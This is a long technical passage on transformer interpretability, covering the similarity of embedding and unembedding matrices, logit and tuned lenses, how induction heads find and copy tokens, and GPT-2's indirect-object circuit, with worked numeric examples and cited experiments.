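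In untied models, a token's input and output vectors are usually close to right angles. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) found this in several such models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Guha takes this to mean that the model moves from an input space to a distinct output space along the residual stream. But the vectors are also at right angles in the two-token example, where the two codes differ only by a rotation. A cosine near zero therefore shows that the vectors differ, but not whether the codes have the same structure.

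Lopardo and colleagues compared token vectors in a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. For each pair of matrices, they calculated the average cosine between a token's two vectors, first with no adjustment, then after the best rotation, and then after the best linear map, which can also stretch and squash the space.

| Matrices compared | No adjustment | Best rotation | Best linear map |
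|---|---|---|---|
| Untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| Untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |

The top row repeats the rotation example with a trained model. Before any rotation, a token's input and output vectors are on average almost exactly at right angles. The best rotation raises the score to only 0.440, compared with 1 in the toy model. Even 0.440 somewhat overstates the resemblance, because fitting a rotation makes any two matrices look a little alike. For random matrices as wide as those in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best rotation gives about 0.17. So the two codes of a trained model share some structure, but one is far from being a rotated version of the other.

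The linear map in the last column is closely related to a copying matrix. The matrix that best predicts unembedding vectors from embeddings, in the least-squares sense, is

W_fit = (sum of w_U(k) w_E(k)ᵀ) × (sum of w_E(k) w_E(k)ᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor is W_copy, and the second corrects for overlaps between embeddings. If the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the correction would only change the scale. The score of 0.574 therefore indicates how well a copying matrix as wide as the stream could rebuild a token's output vector from its input vector. That may sound too low for reliable copying, but, as with the 64-number bottleneck, the copied token only has to match the result better than other tokens do. Most other tokens will have a much lower cosine with it. (Lopardo and colleagues do not discuss copying, so this reading of their figures is an inference.)

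They also asked what happens when one matrix serves as both input and output. The tied matrix was closer to the untied output matrix (0.719) than to the untied input matrix (0.525). Similarly, the tied matrix of GPT-Neo-2.7B was closer to the output matrix of Pythia-2.8B, which is untied, than to its input matrix (0.637 against 0.507). Of a token's ten nearest neighbours in the tied OLMo matrix, 73% were also among its neighbours in the untied output matrix, compared with 50% for the untied input matrix.

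Lopardo and colleagues trace this to the early part of training. The output matrix is right next to the loss, and in the first 1,000 steps of a tied run, the output side supplied about 70% of the shared matrix's gradient. (The output matrix also limits how much of the gradient reaches the layers below. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) eases this bottleneck with a separate copying output.) To test the explanation, they multiplied the gradient from the input side by five. After 10,000 steps, the shared matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, and each setting had only one training run. The two OLMo models were also trained on different versions of the data, so tying may not explain the whole gap between 0.719 and 0.525.

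For copying, this means that a token in a tied model enters the stream in something close to an output code. If that code were enough to make something an output representation, the model would have one before its first layer ran. But the token represented there is the one the model has just read, which is rarely the one that comes next. So in tied models, the code can't be what separates input representations from output representations.

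### An index of similarity, and how it changes in training

*Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) combines four comparisons of the embedding and unembedding matrices into one index. One compares their overall patterns of similarity between tokens. Two others rotate one matrix onto the other as closely as possible, then measure the remaining mismatch and the average cosine between each token's two vectors. The last is the share of a token's ten nearest neighbours that the two matrices have in common.

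Raw values of these measures are hard to interpret, so Saldaña Ulloa rescaled each one to put two independent random matrices at 0 and a tied model at 1. The index is the average of the four rescaled values. Six untied Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters scored between 0.23 and 0.35, with no clear trend by size. The models differed more in nearest neighbours, of which the two matrices shared 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model but only 16% in the smallest.

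Every component of the index ignores rotations, so the two-token example would score a perfect 1 even though neither token keeps its vector. A high score would mean that the two codes have the same layout, but a head might still have to rotate every vector to copy. The low scores are more informative because they mean that these models' input and output codes differ by more than a rotation, which agrees with the OLMo figures.

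Saldaña Ulloa also followed the 160-million-parameter Pythia model through training. On the measure of overall pattern alone, the similarity of the input and output matrices rose from 0.015 to a peak of 0.494 after 4,000 steps, then fell to 0.210 by the end. By then, the output matrix had moved about 3.2 times as far from its starting point as the input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues had already reported that output matrices move more. Saldaña Ulloa split the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency and found that the ratio was between 3.2 and 3.4 in every group. The gap should have been widest for rare tokens if it arose because every training step adjusts the output vectors of all tokens but changes a token's input vector only when the token appears in the text.

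The paper compares the two matrices to the brain's separate systems for reading and writing. Saldaña Ulloa had hoped to show that the two abilities also fail together in a model's behaviour, but did not succeed. The reading test checked whether the model preferred a word to a competitor, and the writing test checked whether it would produce the word. A model that produces a word as its top choice has already ranked it above the competitor, so the two results could hardly be independent. A later version used two scores that both included the probability of the same word, which made them rise and fall together anyway. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the statistic linking the two abilities, the comparison between that statistic and the index, and a separate measure for models with distinct encoder and decoder parts. The index is calculated from the weights and depends on none of these.

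### Reading the layers in between

The logit lens is a way to see what happens between the embedding and unembedding matrices. You apply the unembedding to the vector at a middle layer, as if it were the final vector, and look at which tokens get the highest scores. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 LessWrong post, *interpreting GPT*, which applies it to GPT-2, a tied model whose largest version has 48 layers.

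nostalgebraist had expected early layers to look like the input, late layers to look like the output, and a gradual change in the middle. Instead, the input token disappeared from the top of the list almost immediately. After a single layer the lens showed either a rough guess about the next token or nonsense, and later layers refined the guess. The post at first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input. After suggestions from readers, nostalgebraist checked how highly each layer still ranked the input token and softened the conclusion. The token often stayed in the top few hundred or few thousand of about 50,000, which is what one would expect if the first layer had buried the embedding under larger additions.

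In one of the examples, GPT-2 has to copy a word. After a statement that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, the text continues "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma". At the position of the last "say", "plasma" ranks low through almost the whole network and reaches the top only in the last few layers. But at the position where "plasma" first occurs, later layers preserve it strikingly well.

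The simplest explanation is that the word stays at its first position, in a form close to its embedding, until a late head moves it to "say". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head could pass the word on with little or no change of code. The word could instead reach "say" much earlier, in a code that the unembedding doesn't decode, and late layers could then translate it. The lens would show the same thing in both cases, so telling them apart would require an intervention, such as switching off heads that attend from "say" to "plasma" at different depths.

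The example also shows that the lens detects a token's code but gives little information about the code's role. At the first position, a high rank for "plasma" reflects the word already there and doesn't mean the model expects it twice in a row. At "say", a high rank does mean that the model expects "plasma" next.

nostalgebraist suspected that the model preserves rare or surprising tokens so that it can copy them later. That would make sense, but the evidence is thin. In another text, the pieces of the name "GPT" were not especially well preserved, although that was the first time the name appeared.

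### Where the shift happens, and what it leaves out

Lys and colleagues used the same kind of reading to locate the shift from input to output in Gemma-2-2B, a tied model with 26 layers. On 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, they recorded how often the five best matches at each layer included the current token and how often they included the next one. They also calculated where the stream lay between the embeddings of those two tokens. With h for the stream, e_in for the embedding of the current token and e_out for that of the next, this is

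p = (h − e_in) · (e_out − e_in) / |e_out − e_in|²

which is 0 at the current token and 1 at the next. Lys and colleagues place the shift at around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B also shifted, at other depths.

The layer is an average over tokens that behave quite differently. In a passage about the Fourier transform containing the words "musical chord into", the position of "musical" still decoded as "musical" at layer 20 and then switched to "instrument". The position of "chord" decoded as itself up to layer 9, and from layer 18 as "into", the correct next word. At the position of "into", the word itself no longer appeared in the readings by layer 7. Between decoding as the input token and decoding as a prediction, many positions decoded to unrelated fragments, including names from computer code. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token dropped out of the top readings after one layer.

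These measurements compare each position with its own current token and its own next token. They don't track a token as a copying path carries it from one position to another. Lys and colleagues did not set out to study copying, so what follows is an inference from their method.

In the lighthouse story, we can see a clear change from input to output at both "Zelmira" and "find" and still not know what happened to the name on its way from the first position to the second.

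The three-token model from the discussion of copying heads shows that a position can shift completely from input to output without any token changing its code. Its input and output embeddings are tied, and its head passes vectors on without rotating them. At the last position of "A B C", the stream starts as C's vector, (0, 0, 1). The head then adds (3.6, 0.2, 0.2), mostly from A, which makes (3.6, 0.2, 1.2). The logit lens gives C before the head and A after it, and p jumps from 0 to 1.7, so the position has shifted completely by either measure. But A's vector went from (1, 0, 0) to (3.6, 0, 0), which is the same direction. The position shifted because A's vector became larger than C's.

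If a token is immediately repeated, as in "very very", e_in and e_out are the same and p is undefined. So the measure can't be applied in the one case where the copied token might never have to leave its position.

Lys and colleagues then tested whether leftover information about the current token interferes with the prediction. They trained small models of 150 million parameters with a learned gate that could weaken the residual stream at any of the 12 layers. Accuracy rose on all four test sets, but by less than one percentage point. During training, the gate came to act almost entirely near the end of the network. This would be compatible with copying, since later positions may need to read a token from the middle layers, and by the last layers few heads remain that could still read it.

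### When the unembedding is the wrong decoder

A logit lens works only if the middle layers use roughly the same code as the output. nostalgebraist noted that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, keep all the information and make the lens useless. The two-token model does this on a small scale. Before the rotation, its unembedding gives A the higher score whichever token is there. GPT-2 probably avoids the problem because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a code tends to persist unless changing it reduces the training loss.

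*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens gave poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers. It also systematically favoured some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by less than 0.01 bits.

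Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a translator for each layer. It multiplies the stream by a learned matrix A_ℓ and adds a learned vector b_ℓ before applying the unembedding:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = logit lens applied to (A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues train each translator to match the model's final prediction at the same position as closely as possible. In the two-token model, the translator could learn the 90-degree rotation and read A and B correctly. In real models, the tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens did. It also seemed to rely on features that the model uses. In Pythia 410M, the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's prediction also tended to most affect the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

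The tuned lens could show whether "plasma" is already present at "say" in another code before the last layers. But because the translator corrects for differences in code, a correct reading no longer shows that the token has kept its vector. The translator is also trained to match the model's final prediction. At the first "plasma", that prediction is whatever should follow the word, perhaps a comma, so training doesn't teach the translator to bring out "plasma" itself, however well the stream preserves it for later heads.

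Tying doesn't make early layers easier to read in this way. Lopardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. They didn't use logit lenses because they could not assume that all layers share a code. At the input, the lens's prediction differed from the model's final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. They take this as a sign that a matrix shaped for output works poorly for early layers, though they acknowledge that later layers may compensate.

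In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained for one layer to other layers. The translators worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers, and generally worse the more the statistics of the two layers differed. This suggests that the code of the stream drifts gradually over many layers rather than changing at a single point. A head that copies across positions can still change a token's code in one step, since its OV circuit writes a new vector at the destination.

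## How induction heads find and carry a token

A copying head in a one-layer model chooses what to copy by comparing the current token with each earlier token. This comparison helps little when a text contains the made-up name "Vex Tor" and, some lines later, "Vex" again. "Tor" is the likely next token because it followed "Vex" the first time, but nothing at the position of "Tor" records which token came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) says the task takes two layers because "Tor" and the second "Vex" share no information until an earlier layer supplies some.

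When "Vex Tor" appears in a text and "Vex" appears again later, two heads can work together to predict "Tor". In an early layer, a previous-token head copies each token's identity to the next position, so Tor's position also records that Vex came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second Vex attends to the position with that record and copies its token, Tor. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain the name by analogy with inductive reasoning: if Tor followed Vex once, it is more likely to do so again.

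### From "Vex" to "Tor" in numbers

Suppose the text is a start marker followed by "Vex Tor Sol Vex", and the residual stream holds six numbers at each position. The first three identify the token: (1, 0, 0) for Vex, (0, 1, 0) for Tor and (0, 0, 1) for Sol. The last three are initially zero, and the start marker is all zeros.

The previous-token head puts all its attention on the position just before the current one. It copies the first three numbers there into the last three numbers here. After the first layer, the stream looks like this:

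| Position | Token | First three numbers | Last three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vex | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Tor | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | Sol | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | Vex | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

At the last position, the induction head forms a query from the first three numbers, which are (1, 0, 0) for Vex. It forms each position's key from the last three numbers at that position. The dot product of query and key is 1 at Tor's position and 0 everywhere else. If the head multiplies these products by 5, the softmax gives Tor's position 97% of the attention.

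The OV circuit then copies the first three numbers from the positions the head attends to, multiplied by 4. This adds about 3.9 to Tor's number at the last position and less than 0.1 to the others. If the model is tied and its unembedding uses only the first three numbers, Tor's logit is about 3.9, Vex's is about 1.05 (nearly all from the direct path), and Sol's is close to 0. Tor's probability is then about 93%.

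If another name replaced both occurrences of Vex, the model would still predict Tor, because Vex affects the prediction only through the match between its two occurrences. If another name replaced Tor, the model would predict that name instead.

### The key-composition term

The same steps can be written for any vocabulary. Let P be the W_OV of an ideal previous-token head. After the first layer, the stream at position j is W_E t_j + P W_E t_(j−1), the token's own embedding plus a recoded copy of the one before. The induction head compares this with the current token's embedding at position i, using a matrix W_QK. Leaving out the terms in which the query uses its own previous-token record, the attention score before the softmax is

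score from i to j = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t_j + t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E) t_(j−1)

The first term compares the current token with the candidate, the only comparison a head in a one-layer model can make. The second compares the current token with the token before the candidate. Olsson and colleagues call this key composition, because the later head builds its key from an earlier head's output. In the small models they analyzed, every induction head had such a term, and the matrix in its brackets had mostly positive eigenvalues. These suggest that tokens match themselves, whereas positive eigenvalues in an OV circuit suggest copying.

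An induction head therefore has two tables with strong diagonals. The matching table has a large entry for Vex with Vex, and the copying table has a large entry for Tor with Tor. Neither needs an entry that links Vex to Tor. The direct path needs a separate entry for every pair like "Barack" and "Obama", but the induction circuit covers all pairs with two diagonals, each with one entry per token. The circuit can therefore continue a pair of names that never occurred together in training.

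### Finding the token by its position

GPT-2 seems to have a second way of finding Tor. It adds a vector to each embedding to mark the token's position, and heads can move these vectors just as they move tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head at the second Vex attends to the first Vex and copies its position instead of its identity. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Olsson and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic.

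A set of exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on reverse-engineering transformers, constructs both versions by hand. Its positional version treats positions as points on circles, so moving one token forward is a rotation. If each position is 30 degrees further round than the last, the first Vex, at position 1, has the vector (0.87, 0.50). Rotating this by 30 degrees gives (0.50, 0.87), the vector for position 2, where Tor is.

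The shifted position goes into the induction head's query, so this is query composition. *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* reports that three first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small put almost all their attention on earlier copies of the current token. The first step requires this, but the finding doesn't show that induction heads use these heads' output.

*Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of both circuits, adds that the positional version seems to form less easily, and that in many models it can't form in this way at all. Models with rotary position encoding, for example, apply position only when they compare queries with keys, so an OV circuit has no position vector to move. Such a model might work out positions from other clues, but the walkthrough's author knew of no induction head that did so.

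### The carried route and the address route

Tor and Vex affect the prediction by different routes. On the carried route, Tor's identity goes from its embedding, through the induction head's OV circuit, to the logits. On the address route, Vex's identity goes from the first Vex to the key at Tor's position, where it is compared with the query from the second Vex. The comparison produces a single number, the attention weight of 97%. Vex can't be recovered from this number because any other repeated token would have produced the same one.

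The second Vex does have its own connection to the logits, the direct path, which supplied most of its 1.05 in the example, but the induction circuit doesn't use that path.

The table shows what changes on each route. Its entries are inferences from the mechanism, and none of the sources states them in these terms.

| What moves | Code | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor, to the logits | Can stay the same in a tied model; has to change if the output code differs | Same token | From a record of the text to a prediction |
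| First Vex, to the key at Tor's position | Changes | Same token, until the match reduces it to a number | From a record of the text to an address |
| Second Vex, to the query | Can change | Same token, until the match reduces it to a number | From a record of the current token to a search term |
| Position of the first Vex, in GPT-2's version | Changes | Changes from one position to the next | From a record of a place to an address |

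A replication gives some direct evidence that the code changes on the address route. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described it in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer models without MLPs, the previous-token head wrote its information to a new part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK matrix translated it back to the usual token embedding. The code for Vex would therefore change and change back without ever becoming an output representation.

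It is harder to say exactly where Tor changes its role. In the six-number example, the unembedding reads the induction head's output immediately, so a copy of Tor at the last position is already a prediction. But in the 24-layer and 40-layer models that Olsson and colleagues studied, most induction heads were in the first half of the network. The induction head's weights don't determine whether the layers above use the copied vector as a prediction or as a record that Tor came next last time, to be weighed against other evidence.

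### Removing one route and keeping the other

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested the two routes separately. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs, with eight heads in each layer, on a matching task. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. For example, the answer to "A 0 B 1 A" is 0. The researchers assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the weights could not store which label belonged to which character.

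The trained model was right 99.99% of the time. Three of its first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and Singh and colleagues removed all three in two tests. In one test, they held the second layer's attention weights at their original values, which preserved the result of the search. In the other, they let the attention weights change but preserved the vectors that the second layer moves.

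| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention preserved | Accuracy with moved vectors preserved |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The top row is what one would expect if the previous-token record is only an address. Likewise, in the six-number example, deleting the last three numbers at every position makes no difference if the attention stays fixed, because neither the OV circuit nor the unembedding reads them. If the head recomputes its attention, every key is zero, so it spreads its attention evenly and the model predicts Vex, with a logit of 2.6 against 0.8 for Tor.

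Singh and colleagues also cut the direct connection from all the first-layer heads to the output and left the second layer unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. The address was therefore essential for finding the label but had almost no other effect on the output.

The bottom row is more surprising. The other five heads contributed to the vector that the induction heads carried, so in this model the label reached the output partly through two heads in succession, which Olsson and colleagues had not seen in their models. The carried route can therefore have more than one step, and the code could change at each one.

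The separation may be less clear in language than in this task. The task used characters only as addresses and labels only as answers, but any word in a text can be both. In "Vex Tor Sol", Tor is the answer after Vex and the address for Sol.

### Learning to match and learning to copy

Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into five computations:

1. The first-layer head attends to the previous token.
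2. It copies that token to the current position.
3. The second-layer head reads its query, its key and the vector it will move from the right parts of the stream.
4. It matches the query with the key.
5. It copies the moved vector to the output.

The address route consists of steps 1, 2 and 4 and the query and key parts of step 3. The carried route consists of step 5 and the rest of step 3.

The model soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence rather than among all five, which brought its accuracy to 50%. Accuracy stayed there for a long time and then rose suddenly. Researchers had mostly explained such jumps by the difficulty of matching, and assumed that copying was easy.

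Singh and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the computation fixed at their ideal values from the start, a method they call clamping. When they supplied perfect attention, the model only had to learn copying, and its loss fell smoothly. When they supplied perfect copying, the loss still plateaued briefly and then dropped suddenly, which took about 50,000 iterations, compared with 200,000 in the full network. When they supplied both copying and the first layer, the model also learned the rest of the matching much more smoothly.

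They conclude that the jump occurs because the previous-token head, the match and the copy have to work together. A simple model in the paper suggests why. If success depends on the product of three quantities that are all near zero, improving any one of them hardly helps, so learning is slow until all three have grown a little.

Adding more characters slowed only the learning of the match, while adding more labels slowed only the learning of the copy. More characters presumably require more precise addresses, and more labels require an OV circuit that can distinguish more tokens. These separate effects suggest that finding a token and carrying it are different operations.

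In one variation, the researchers fixed a head's attention entirely on the wrong label. The network still learned the task by copying both labels from the sequence and subtracting the wrong one. Moving a token's identity to the last position therefore doesn't determine whether the token becomes more likely or less likely.

### Repeated random tokens

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model found a token earlier in the context or would have guessed it anyway. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit.

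The attention test used a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeated four times. Associations learned in training could not supply the next token. A simple copying head also could not do well by attending to tokens that were plausible in the context, because no token was more plausible than the others. A separate test measured copying as the share of a head's boost to the logits that went to the token it attended to.

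Heads with one property often lack the other. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* applied both tests to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The top 5% on each test is about 51 heads, but only 7 heads were in the top 5% on both.

 

The 2026 paper used these cut-offs to check whether ten heads that respond to a user's opinion were induction heads, and none passed both tests. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads in the model would pass both by chance. More than that pass, so matching and copying do go together, but most of the heads that are best at one are not among the best at the other.

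Olsson and colleagues also followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models showed neither this rise nor induction heads.

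With this change, the models became better at completing the name "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* after it had already occurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Induction correctly matched the earlier "Mrs" but led to the wrong next token.

Timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement, so the researchers changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key from the position before:

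new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This supplies the shifted key without a previous-token head. One-layer models now showed the sudden improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In such a model, Vex's identity can affect the key at Tor's position without ever entering the residual stream there. The address route therefore doesn't need a stored representation of "preceded by Vex", let alone one that later turns into an output.

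### Switching the heads off

For small models, Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. They ran the model once and recorded all its attention weights, then ran it again with those weights fixed and one head's output set to zero. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They consider the results for small models with MLPs only suggestive of how much in-context learning the heads account for. They did not run the test on their largest models, where it would have taken a lot of compute.

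Fixing the attention weights means that this method mostly measures the carried route. Removing a previous-token head would do little damage in such a test, even though the induction head can't find anything without it. (This is an inference from the design, but the 99.85% accuracy in the experiment by Singh and colleagues illustrates it.)

Scherlis's replication tested the heads' attention patterns by replacing them with simple rules. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one token back avoided 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, avoided about 65%. Matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%. The textbook description of the previous-token head was therefore nearly complete, but about a quarter of the induction head's value came from behavior these rules didn't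 capture.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the pair of heads as sufficient in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism as more complex in larger models with MLPs. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They arranged a few random tokens in several orders and repeated these chunks in a shuffled sequence. The same token was followed by different tokens in different chunks, so matching on one token was not enough to predict the next one.

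When Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. These results are stronger evidence about pretrained models than the timing of a jump in training. But they don't isolate the carried route, because later heads may also use the induction heads' output to decide where to attend.

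In another test of the address, the researchers took the 1.5-billion-parameter model and removed a single head that attends one token back. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it could hardly pick out the one from the right chunk. An address can therefore contain more than the preceding token. An induction head in the same model could use such context in English. After a text about seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, the prompt mentioned the Alamo again and ended in "San". The head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a head in an earlier layer attended to both about equally.

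### Training without a reward for induction

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, studied what happens when training does not reward a model for induction. They call their training method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. Whenever a pair of neighbouring tokens had already occurred in the same context, they left the second token of the repeat out of the loss. The model could still read "Vex Tor" twice, but predicting the second "Tor" did not lower its loss.

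The experiment compared two models with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. To test copying, each model was given a sequence of 25 random tokens followed by the same sequence again, and had to predict the last token. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower in relative terms than the ordinary model's.

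The researchers also trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens but choosing them at random. At that point, the ordinary model copied correctly 93.7% of the time, the randomly masked model 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The HAPAX model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens the researchers excluded, not how many.

HAPAX does more than remove a reward, however. Suppose "Vex" has occurred before, followed by "Tor", and now occurs again. If the next token is "Tor", it doesn't count towards the loss. If it does count, it must be something other than "Tor". Among the tokens that count, the induction head's suggestion is always wrong, so training should favour a model that lowers it. (The paper notes an incentive not to repeat text; the argument from the masking rule is an inference.)

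The heads' behavior fits this explanation. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached an attention score above 80% on the induction test at some point in training, but only one did in the HAPAX model. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest matching scores, six lowered the logit of the token they had found, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. These six heads still found Tor but made it a less likely prediction, so the address route had survived in weaker form while the effect of the carried route had reversed.

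Some matching may survive because its first step is useful for other things. For example, previous-token heads can help a model assemble words from several tokens. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with such heads from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The highest matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, which is still very low. But the heads that responded most were also among the best at matching when training ended.

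A model can also work with fewer induction heads if it has another way to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a separate copying output had 4 induction heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15.

HAPAX reduced other in-context learning much less than it reduced copying. In each of 34 tasks, the model saw five examples and had to produce an answer of the same kind, such as "Cairo" for Egypt after other countries and their capitals. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some tasks the right answer sometimes appeared among the examples, where a model could copy it. With those cases excluded, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

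These accuracies are low, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, although two further runs and two 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. The results count against the idea that models must suddenly form induction heads before they can learn anything else from context. They don't show that a model can learn from context without any induction, since the HAPAX model kept some. It also developed concept-copying heads like those in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*.

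## Copying names and facts from ordinary text

An induction head uses a repeated token to find what to copy, but ordinary text often doesn't contain one. In the lighthouse story, the word "find" may not have occurred before. The model then has to infer from context that a name should come next, and which name, before it can copy one. That inference might change how the model represents the name, or only affect where a head attends.

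### Choosing between Mary and John

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the paper calls the task indirect object identification. Simple induction would wrongly predict "the", because that word followed the only earlier "to".

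They generated sentences like this from 15 templates, using random single-token names. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and its average probability was 49%.

One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this:

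1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the token after it, and record where the first "John" was.
2. At the last position, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring this record forward.
3. Name mover heads, also at the last position, use the record in their queries. It makes them attend less to "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary" and copy that.

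Suppose a name mover ignores everything except names and would otherwise give "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" the same attention score. Mary would get a third of the attention. If the S-inhibition heads lower the score of each "John" by 3, Mary's share rises to e³ / (e³ + 2), or 91%. (These numbers are only an illustration. In GPT-2 Small, the name movers gave the right name 59% of their attention on average.)

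Wang and colleagues found the name movers with a method they call path patching. They replaced each head's output in turn with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. The correct name's lead fell most when they replaced the outputs of three heads, which are in the tenth and eleventh of the model's 12 layers.

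They then checked whether these heads copy names in general. For each name, they took the residual stream at the name's position after the first layer's MLP and calculated what the head would output if it attended only there:

logits for the name = W_U × normalise(W_OV x)

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%. This test is more lenient than checking whether a token raises its own logit most, but the top five are still only one in 10,000 of the tokens in the vocabulary.

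Like the matrix M, the copy score tests for content rather than code. Unlike M, it includes what the first layer adds to the embedding, but it leaves out what later layers add.

### Where the choice happens

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from John by passing on the name itself or its position. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which these two signals conflicted and found that both mattered, but position mattered more.

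Wang and colleagues traced the position signal to the heads at the second "John". Replacing those heads' outputs with those from sentences with a different position signal did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. When the other sentence had a different name in the same position, the replacement did less than 8% as much damage. They describe this as communication by pointers, in which heads share the location of information instead of copying it. Two of the heads involved are induction heads, but here their output marks a position.

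By the time the information about John reaches the name movers, it has largely changed from his name to the position of his name in the text, and it lowers their attention weight on John. Mary's name passes through one name mover directly to the logits. Information about who gave the drink to whom affects the attention weights but doesn't change the vector that carries her name.

The architecture partly guarantees this. Attention only looks back, so the stream at "Mary" is exactly the same if the sentence continues "Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. Nothing at that position can mark Mary as the answer. The name can only change from a record of the text to a prediction once a head has moved it to the end. (The account of the two routes is an inference from the circuit, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss it in these terms.)

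If the model finds Mary by eliminating John, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink, the model ranked John above Mary 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

The circuit only partly explains the model's behavior. On its own, it achieved 87% of the model's average logit difference, but Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers even before the removal. GPT-2 Small therefore has several possible paths for the same name, and a result about one path may not hold for the others.

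### The same heads in larger models and other tasks

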